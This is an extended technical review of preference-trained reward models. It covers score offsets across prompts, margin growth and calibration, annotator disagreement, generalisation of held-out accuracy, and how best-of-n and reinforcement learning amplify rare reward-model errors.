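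A likely explanation is that the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it doesn't set each prompt's offset separately, even though any offsets would give the same loss. Suppose it learns from comparisons to score a complete answer 2 points higher than an incomplete one. If both responses to one prompt are complete and both responses to another are incomplete, the complete ones will each score 2 points higher. No labelled pair compared responses across the two prompts, but the 2-point gap reflects a real difference in quality.

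Other features produce meaningless offsets. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so if the network simply adds some amount to the score for the prompt's topic or length, that amount cancels in every margin, and training on the comparisons can't correct it. A trained model's offsets therefore mix useful information about quality with these uncorrected amounts.

Several of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements fit this account. They split each HelpSteer prompt's four responses into two halves and compared the reward model's average score on one half with the human average on the other. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31 for the six models, not far below the 0.38 between the human averages of the two halves. The scores therefore contain information about the prompt, not just about the particular response. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation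 between average scores and average ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. This information seems to depend on scoring the response together with its prompt, as one would expect if it reflects how well the response answers the question.

Some of the differences in scores between prompts also seem to be meaningless. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores is between prompts, while the human ratings show essentially no such variation. Responses to longer prompts tended to get lower scores, although people rated them about the same as responses to shorter prompts.

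Hasanaliyev and colleagues found further evidence that the offsets aren't random. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and scored them with three reward models trained on comparisons. A linear model given only a numerical representation of the prompt predicted 22% to 59% of the variation in average scores on new prompts. If every prompt's offset were an independent random number large enough to dominate the scores, hardly any of this variation would be predictable. But a predictable offset isn't necessarily useful, since a penalty for long prompts would also be easy to predict. Their success at routing doesn't show whether the offsets are useful, because routing compares scores on the same prompt, which cancels the offset.

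They suggest two explanations, which they call speculation. The first is that preference datasets have many prompts and few responses to each, so a network may generalise better if it uses one scale for all of them. The second is that some responses, such as refusals to answer, lose on almost any prompt. If the network gives refusals about the same low score everywhere, they become a shared reference point that puts answers to different prompts on a common scale. No one has yet tested either explanation by training otherwise identical reward models with and without such shared responses.

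### One threshold for every prompt

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *WILDREWARD* that a reward model in a real product should give scores that are comparable across queries, so that developers can use one threshold to screen out unacceptable answers. They trained WildReward on 186,000 responses from real conversations. A language model inferred the user's satisfaction with each response on a four-level scale, mostly from the user's next message. WildReward learned to predict this level by ordinal regression, so its scores have a fixed range from 1 to 4.

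Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 other responses by measuring how often it scored a response the user liked above one the user disliked, usually in a different conversation. It did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons. However, its training and test labels came from the same kind of conversations and the same labelling process, so it had an advantage apart from its loss function. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer test, the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six other models. Centring lowered its result by 0.165 points.

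Fixed thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six. Some of that increase may be because the responses in HelpSteer2 are better, since they come from different language models. But the developer can't tell how much from the scores alone, so they need new ratings for a new kind of prompt.

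### Does a better filter produce a better model?

Developers usually filter a dataset to train a language model on what remains. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered training data once with raw scores and once with centred scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set. The responses shared by both sets made up only 30% of their combined size. But each trained model won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model, and neither was clearly better than the other.

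The test was too weak to show that the choice of filter is unimportant. Neither dataset improved the model much, and the two AI judges were unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave the same verdict on only about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth.

A higher average rating may also be the wrong aim for training data. A filter can raise the average by keeping many good answers to easy questions and dropping the hard questions. Centring spreads the selection more evenly over prompts, which lowers average quality but may preserve examples of what the model still needs to learn. We can't tell from the HelpSteer ratings whether average quality or keeping those examples matters more.

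### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

Scores can also fail in the opposite way, tracking quality well across prompts but ranking the responses to any one prompt poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports this failure in language models that judge responses by scoring each one from 0 to 100. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models, and compared GPT-5's scores with an existing quality label for each response.

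Using GPT-5's scores for best-of-n captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels over all the responses. GPT-5 gave the top score to the best response 31.6% of the time, after breaking ties at random, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the variation was between prompts: 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the labels. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation weights the two kinds of agreement by how much variation each covers, so the contribution from within prompts is about

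√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06.

If GPT-5's scores had been shuffled among the four responses to each prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41, even though its choices would have been no better than random.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve this. Landesberg found that converting five judges' scores to a better-fitting scale, without reversing their order, raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% but barely changed the quality of the choices. Easy test cases can also hide the problem. Adding one deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

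Part of the failure is specific to judges that write down a number. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, having it compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. A pairwise-trained reward model gives finely graded scores, so it should rarely produce ties. Its scores can still differ greatly between prompts and inflate an overall correlation, as the HelpSteer2 measurements suggest, but Landesberg didn't test such models.

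The overall correlation was still useful for comparing judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, it ranked the five judges in the same order as the improvement they captured, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. The within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. Five judges are too few to establish which measure ranks judges better, but the overall correlation seems more misleading about how well a judge will choose than about which judge to use.

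## What determines the gap between chosen and rejected scores

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, so adding the same offset to both doesn't change it. Often no finite gap minimises the loss, so the final gap depends on how long training lasts. It also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses.

### Margins grow more and more slowly

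The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin (the chosen score minus the rejected score) shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.02 at a margin of 4. It never reaches zero, so each further training step on a correctly ranked pair still widens the margin a little.

If gradient descent adjusted the two scores directly, a step with learning rate 0.1 would add 0.2 × (1 − sigmoid(margin)) to the margin. Starting from equal scores, the margin would reach 2 after about 40 steps, 4 after about 290, 6 after about 2,000 and 8 after about 15,000. Each further 2 points takes roughly seven times as many steps as the previous 2.

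In a real network all the pairs share the same weights, so the loss can approach zero only if some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. Statisticians call such data separable. Starting from that setting, each doubling of the final layer's weights lowers the loss on every pair. The loss approaches zero, but no finite weights reach it.

A reward model can fit all its training labels even when annotators got some of them wrong. A final layer with 4,096 weights can produce any margins on 4,096 pairs, provided the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent, so it can fit the wrong labels along with the rest. Training the whole network adds far more freedom. Most preference datasets also have only one label per pair, so they contain no conflicting labels for the same pair.

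### What gradient descent does with separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow in logistic regression. Their theorem covers predictors without a constant term, which suits the final layer of a reward model because the constant cancels out of every margin. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

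w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. Every margin therefore grows roughly in proportion to log t, while the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

The shape of the loss determines the direction ŵ. Once margins are large, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin has a magnitude close to exp(−margin), so the gradient for a pair with a margin of 3 is about 140 times as large as for a pair with a margin of 8. The pairs with the smallest margins therefore dominate training, and the weights slowly turn towards the direction that raises the smallest margin most.

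On new data, larger weights make the mistakes more expensive. If ŵ ranks even one validation pair the wrong way round, that pair's margin becomes more and more negative, and the validation loss eventually grows in proportion to log t. Accuracy can improve at the same time. Soudry and colleagues showed this with an image classifier:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
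| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

They advise developers to use the validation error to decide when to stop training, and to ignore the validation loss. This is reasonable if the developer only needs a ranking, for example for best-of-n. But the loss is rising because the model has become too confident in its mistakes, so the advice is bad for anyone who uses the size of the margins.

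The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer, and Soudry and colleagues found that the optimiser Adam leads to a different direction from ŵ. But any optimiser that drives the loss on every pair to zero must make every margin grow without bound.

### The cost of large margins when labels are noisy

If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the ideal margin is 0.85, by the log-odds formula given earlier. The table shows how training the margin beyond 0.85 affects predictions of new labels.

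| Margin | Predicted preference for A | Expected loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.22 | 70% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 2.40 | 70% |

Beyond a margin of about 1.8, the model predicts new labels worse than one that gives both responses the same score, which has a loss of 0.69. Accuracy doesn't reveal this, since A still gets the higher score. The training loss doesn't reveal it either if the dataset's only label for this pair favours A, because the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows.

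*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the predicted probability reaches 1 only if the margin is infinite. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(margin/β), so with an infinite margin it never produces B, however large β is.

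Small samples make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If the true preference for A is 80%, three annotators will all give the same answer 52% of the time, and a single annotator's answer will always look unanimous. Finite margins cause a milder version of the same problem. With β = 1, the ideal margin of 0.85 in the 70% example multiplies the odds of A by 2.3, while a margin of 4 multiplies them by 55 and a margin of 8 by about 3,000.

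Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of this because reward models underfit. In practice, training stops long before the scores approach infinity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, so they think it loses that protection. If they are right, a reward model that fits its training labels less closely can produce a better policy.

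One remedy is to reward the policy with the probability that a response is preferred, instead of the log-odds. This is close to the win-rate rewards of *InfAlign*. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the policy's odds of producing one response over another can change from the reference model's by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, even when everyone prefers the same one.

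### Why similar responses get small margins

So far, the push on a pair has depended only on its margin. That is true of the push on the scores, but training changes weights, and the same push on the scores can change the weights a lot or hardly at all. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of a pair's gradient into two factors. For the final layer the split is exact:

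gradient size = [1 − sigmoid(margin)] × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

The factor in square brackets is the prediction error. The other factor is the representation distance, the length of the difference between the two hidden states. If the hidden states are almost the same, raising one score and lowering the other require nearly opposite changes to the weights, and these cancel.

For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form, assuming that similar hidden states respond similarly to changes in the weights. The bound implies that close pairs get weak updates, but not that distant pairs get strong ones. In their measurements, the gradient grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same margin. In gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, distance had a 0.93 correlation with the margin's sensitivity to all the weights. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the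 correlation was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

The effect on the margin is even larger than the effect on the weights, because distance enters twice. When only the final layer trains, a step of size η on one pair changes that pair's margin by

η × [1 − sigmoid(margin)] × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖².

Suppose two misranked pairs each have a margin of −1, one at a distance of 10 and the other at a distance of 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, one step raises the distant pair's margin by 0.73 and the close pair's by 0.007, a hundredfold difference even though the model was equally wrong about both.

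Xie and colleagues then compared the four categories of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradients, and the two responses in each pair were also the closest together. Responses in safety and ordinary chat pairs were much farther apart. This fits what the pairs contain. A safety pair typically sets a refusal against an answer to a harmful request, and the two share almost no sentences, while many reasoning pairs set a correct program against the same program with a bug.

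In one example, the task is to write a function that finds the largest prime factor of n, where n isn't prime. The correct program checks whether each candidate j divides n and is prime. The rejected program differs by one letter, so it checks whether n is prime instead of whether j is. Since n is never prime, the program returns 1 for every valid input. Because the two texts are so alike, the model learns very little from comparing them with the pairwise loss.

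This seems to conflict with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, in which the pairs with the smallest margins eventually dominate training, but the theorem describes much longer training. A close pair keeps its large prediction error while the distant pairs' errors shrink, so its margin would catch up with enough steps. Reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, which ends long before that. The final margin therefore partly measures how differently the network represented the two responses, and a pair that differs by a fatal bug can get a smaller margin than a pair that differs in tone.

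### Correcting for distance

Xie and colleagues propose a modified loss called NormBT, which gives each pair a weight:

loss = −[μ / (‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖ + ε)] × log sigmoid(margin).

Here μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and one at twice the average counts half as much. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the gradient doesn't push the network to lower the loss by changing the weight. This loss has the same form as the one scaled by preference strength, but its weight comes from the network and needs no extra annotation.

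NormBT equalises how much each pair changes the final layer, but margins can still grow at different rates. In the example above, with μ at 5.5, one step would raise the distant pair's margin by 0.40 and the close pair's by 0.04, a tenfold difference compared with a hundredfold difference without NormBT.

The researchers trained both base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs: a random subset of Unified-Feedback, which combines several open datasets, and the more carefully selected Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. The table shows how many points NormBT added to RewardBench accuracy compared with training on the plain pairwise loss.

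| Base model | Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

(For Llama on Unified-Feedback, the paper's own averages give a gain of 1.7 points, but the average it prints for the plain loss doesn't match its category scores.)

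Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as the explanation predicts. Where the gemma models trained with the two losses disagreed on RewardBench pairs, NormBT's extra correct answers were also concentrated at small distances. Each figure in the table comes from one training run, but a check with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs gave a similar reasoning gain of 5.2 ± 2.1 points. The other categories changed by about half a point or less.

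On Unified-Feedback, NormBT also had a higher average than target margins and loss scaling, which both used real rating differences. For gemma, the averages were 73.6 for NormBT, 72.5 for scaling, 72.3 for the plain loss and 71.2 for target margins. Without the running average, NormBT averaged 67.8, well below the plain loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to the typical distance drifting during training, which changes the size of the weights.

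In a best-of-n test with up to 402 responses per prompt, NormBT picked responses that a larger reward model scored more highly. That larger model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so its scores aren't an independent check. The researchers didn't train a policy with any of their reward models.

NormBT could also make training worse on poor data. Two responses may be close because they differ mainly in one decisive error, or because they are near-duplicates and the annotator chose more or less at random. NormBT strengthens the update in both cases. The data in the NormBT experiments contained few arbitrary choices, because people had curated most of it and pairs with equal ratings had been removed.

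### What limits margins in practice

The simplest way to limit the gap is to stop training early. During the first pass through the data, the network scores each pair before training on its label, so the training loss is a fair estimate of how well it predicts labels it hasn't seen. From the second pass on, the network can lower the loss by memorizing labels.

Rankings can cause the same problem in the first pass, as they did for InstructGPT. Each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs meant up to eight updates on the same text. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, keeping each prompt's pairs together improved validation accuracy and loss. It also took less compute because the network processed each response only once. The loss divides by each prompt's number of pairs. Lambert points out that otherwise a prompt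 with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as one with four (six pairs).

Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and tuned the penalty to keep validation loss 10% to 50% above training loss. They held out about 37% of the comparisons as validation data for each network they trained. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

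Other remedies change the loss itself. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − α, which gives

loss = −(1 − α) log sigmoid(margin) − α log sigmoid(−margin).

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This looks similar, but it changes the predicted probability of the label to 0.05 + 0.9 × sigmoid(margin). Wen and colleagues used a third option, a penalty on the square of each score. The table compares how each loss pushes the margin after a single label. A negative push brings the scores closer together.

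| Loss | Push at −4 | Push at 0 | Push at 2 | Push at 4 | Ideal margin if 70% prefer A | Ideal margin if all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 | No limit |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.66 | 2.20 |
| 10% random answers | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.96 | No limit |
| 0.01 × squared scores (centred on zero) | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.81 | 3.36 |

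Label smoothing limits margins but does little about wrong labels, since the loss gradient with respect to the margin still has a magnitude of 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −4. Assuming that some labels are random answers reduces that magnitude to 0.24, so a careless label on an obvious pair does much less damage, but margins on correctly ranked pairs grow almost as they do under the plain loss. A developer worried about both problems would need both remedies or early stopping. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues put on the sum of the two scores doesn't limit the margin, because scores of 100 and −100 add up to zero.

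A ceiling on the margin can also make rankings worse. Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered gemma's average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 70.0%. They attribute the drop to a weaker gradient, which does the most harm on pairs of similar responses, where the gradient is already small. Adding NormBT raised the average to 73.5%, which supports that explanation. They describe label smoothing as weakening the gradient by the same amount everywhere, but this holds only up to a margin of 2.2, above which the gradient reverses and training shrinks the margin.

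### Does a larger margin mean a more reliable prediction?

A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts a 70% preference, annotators choose the favoured response 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, measures this with the expected calibration error. Pairs are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Suppose 60% of the pairs are in a bin where the model predicted 70% and annotators agreed 66% of the time, and the other 40% are in a bin where it predicted 95% and they agreed 75% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4 percentage points.

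Margins can be well calibrated after some adjustment. Peng and colleagues converted the margins of their model WildReward into probabilities with the formula sigmoid(a × margin + b). They fitted a and b on half the pairs in part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, and found a calibration error below 3 percentage points on the other half. Larger margins therefore went with higher accuracy. But the scale came from fitting a, so the result doesn't show that the raw margins were the right size. WildReward was also trained with ordinal regression rather than the pairwise loss.

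The right scale may differ between prompts, in which case no single value of a can correct the scores for all of them. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of ten prompts, scored them with a reward model trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and plotted the scores against the ranks. The relation differed considerably between prompts, so two responses with the same score margin can be many places apart in the ranking on one prompt and only a few apart on another. They call this miscalibration, but it could be correct, since scores should be close together when all the answers to an easy question are about equally good.

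A small margin is also ambiguous, because people may be evenly split or the network may have been trained on too little similar text to predict their preference. Some reward models therefore predict a range of probabilities. *RewardUQ* tests the two ends separately, counting an error when the lower end is above the true probability or the upper end is below it. A range from 0% to 100% would always pass, so the range must also be narrow to be useful.

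### Margins on pairs that divide annotators

Calibration averages over many pairs, so a model can be well calibrated even if its score gaps don't reflect which pairs people disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets that keep every annotator's judgement. MultiPref has four judgements for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

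Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes. In a sample the researchers read, differences in length were a cause of 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Factual errors or garbled outputs contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

Bradley–Terry reward models were trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on held-out test pairs.

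| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators disagree | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators strongly prefer opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

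The margins carry some information, since pairs that most annotators called a tie got clearly lower probabilities. But on MultiPref, the predictions of the model trained on majority labels were slightly more confident for disputed pairs than for agreed ones, and most confident where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A plausible reason is that people disagree about conspicuous differences, such as when one response lists six points and the other is two sentences long. The network can easily detect such a difference, and the majority label determines which response it learns to score higher.

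Training on all the labels made the models less confident about everything, which brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy. On MultiPref, the model trained on all the labels had an average probability of 0.647 and matched 64.8% of individual judgements, while the model trained on majority labels had an average of 0.762 and matched 66.3%. But the model trained on all the labels still gave agreed and disputed pairs almost the same probability, 0.669 and 0.663. A model that is always 65% confident and right about 65% of the time is calibrated, but a developer can't use its margins to identify unanimous preferences.

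Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin could be used to detect disputed pairs. They measured the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The four Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger released reward models did no better on MultiPref. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.49, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 0.40. Rescaling can't improve these scores because it leaves the order of the margins unchanged.

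This is strong evidence against treating a margin as a measure of how much people agree. Even a model trained on all the labels failed here to identify the pairs people disagreed on, although in theory the pairwise loss recovers the level of agreement from repeated labels.

A reward model that predicts both an average score and a variance for each response, and learns from the strength of each preference as well as its direction, did somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues used the variance and the gap between the averages to look for disputed pairs, which raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy as the ordinary models. A classifier that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. Even at 0.65, the detector gets about a third of such comparisons wrong.

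Replacing the reward model with a language model judge doesn't solve the problem either. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in recent models that compared 24 pairs of data visualisations. The frontier models were more certain than a human panel on 21 to 24 pairs, whereas a perfectly calibrated judge, sampled ten times per pair, would have seemed more certain on about 11.

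## What accuracy on held-out pairs can and cannot show

Accuracy on held-out pairs, which are kept out of training, estimates how often a reward model will correctly order new pairs with the same kinds of prompts, responses and annotators. But developers use the model's scores to train a policy or to choose the best of n responses, and both methods select for high-scoring responses. Those responses can be quite different from the ones in the test pairs.

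### What the test measures

Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on the sign of each margin. Margins of 0.01 and 10 both count as correct, so accuracy does not measure margin size, which matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Noisy labels also put a ceiling on accuracy. By the rough estimate given earlier, each InstructGPT labeller sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only 84% of individual labels. If a model predicts the majority's choice on a share a of the pairs, its expected accuracy is

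0.84a + 0.16(1 − a).

InstructGPT's accuracy of 69.6% on new labellers then corresponds to an a of about 79%. If all pairs were equally difficult, the raw accuracy understates how good the reward model was.

This ceiling applies only to random mistakes. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the test labels share that bias, and a model that learns it scores higher. The same is true of any other shortcut that works in both the training and test pairs, such as favouring certain formatting or a confident tone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A model that always picked the longer response would be 80% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset.

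### Many reward models pass the same test

If two reward models each order 71% of the test pairs correctly, they may get the same 29% wrong, or they may make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 58% of the pairs. Even if they agree on every test pair, they can score other responses very differently. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test don't determine how the model behaves on other inputs.

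In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Test accuracy hardly varied among these reward models. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

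But when two of these models had different pretraining seeds, they picked different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the top two responses may be about equally good. More worryingly, reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the selected response a much lower score than the model that had selected it. Models with the same pretraining seed as that model gave higher scores than those with other seeds, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. The gap did not disappear at the largest size.

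As reinforcement learning trained a policy on one reward model's scores, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, especially if the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

### The same data and loss can generalise differently

A language model can serve as a reward model without a new output layer. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged, gives the score of a response as

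β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

plus an offset that cancels in the margin. This is called an implicit reward model, and direct preference optimisation trains it with the pairwise loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with ordinary, "explicit" ones. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from the same pairs with the same loss.

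| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
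| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. But on maths pairs from another source, the explicit models were nearly perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models scored more than ten points higher on the held-out test, but the implicit ones did better on maths and code, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse kind for those tasks.

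Razin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what one training step does to the score of a new response. If only the final layer of an explicit model trains, the score changes by

η × [1 − sigmoid(margin)] × h(new)·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where η is the learning rate, the margin is that of the training pair, and h is a response's hidden state. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens, and tokens compete. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word makes "Sure" less likely, so training on one good answer can lower the score of another that means the same.

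To test this, they wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to score agreement higher. Both ordered the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always scored disagreement higher.

### Scores that hardly depend on the prompt

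In most preference datasets, each response appears with only one prompt. A network can therefore lower the pairwise loss by learning which responses look good regardless of the prompt. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this, because the test responses also appear only with their own prompts.

Mao and colleagues took response pairs from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, and replaced each prompt with random others. The gaps between the paired responses' scores still centred on their original values. This is consistent with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's evidence that average scores depend on the prompt, because a model can lower both scores when neither response fits the question and leave the gap between them unchanged.

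A clear answer is better than a garbled one for nearly every prompt, but problems arise when the prompt should reverse the preference. To test this, Mao and colleagues copied half the pairs in SHP, an open preference dataset, and swapped the labels in the copies. They added an instruction to each copied prompt asking for a response as long or as short as possible, so that the originally rejected response became the right one. A network can fit both versions only if it uses the instruction, because otherwise the labels contradict each other. Adding these pairs lowered the average RewardBench accuracy of a small Llama model from 52.0% to 46.4%.

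Their remedy splits each score gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average over prompts of sigmoid(gap(x) − g) = 1/2.

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 3 with their own prompt, and 2 and 1 with two other prompts. If all three prompts count equally, the prompt-free gap g is their average, 2, and only the remaining 1 point depends on the actual prompt. The real method gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. Training then focuses on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and leaves the rest for later.

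With the contradictory labels, this method brought accuracy back up to 51.6%. On the length-biased dataset, it raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. The gains were larger with 300,000 pairs of ordinary preference data, where accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method assumes that the two parts add together, which may not be true of every model, so Mao and colleagues use the split only to choose training pairs, not to score responses.

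### How selection finds rare mistakes

A reward model can score one kind of flawed response above everything else and still be about 99.98% accurate on random pairs. This happens if the starting policy writes that kind of response once in 10,000 times and the model orders all other responses perfectly, because only about 2 pairs in 10,000 then contain a flawed response. A test set of 3,000 pairs has a 55% chance of containing none.

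Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n samples is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns a flawed response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Suppose the flawed response scores 1 point more than all the others, which score about the same. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies that response's odds by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, the factor is 148, and the policy writes the flawed response 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy writes it 69% of the time.

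Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the general version. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error, meaning the score minus the true reward. The best policy for the flawed scores is then proportional to

(best policy for the true reward) × exp(e(x, y)/β).

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. Any other error causes distortion that grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. A few large errors can therefore matter far more than many small ones, but pairwise accuracy weights every misordered pair equally.

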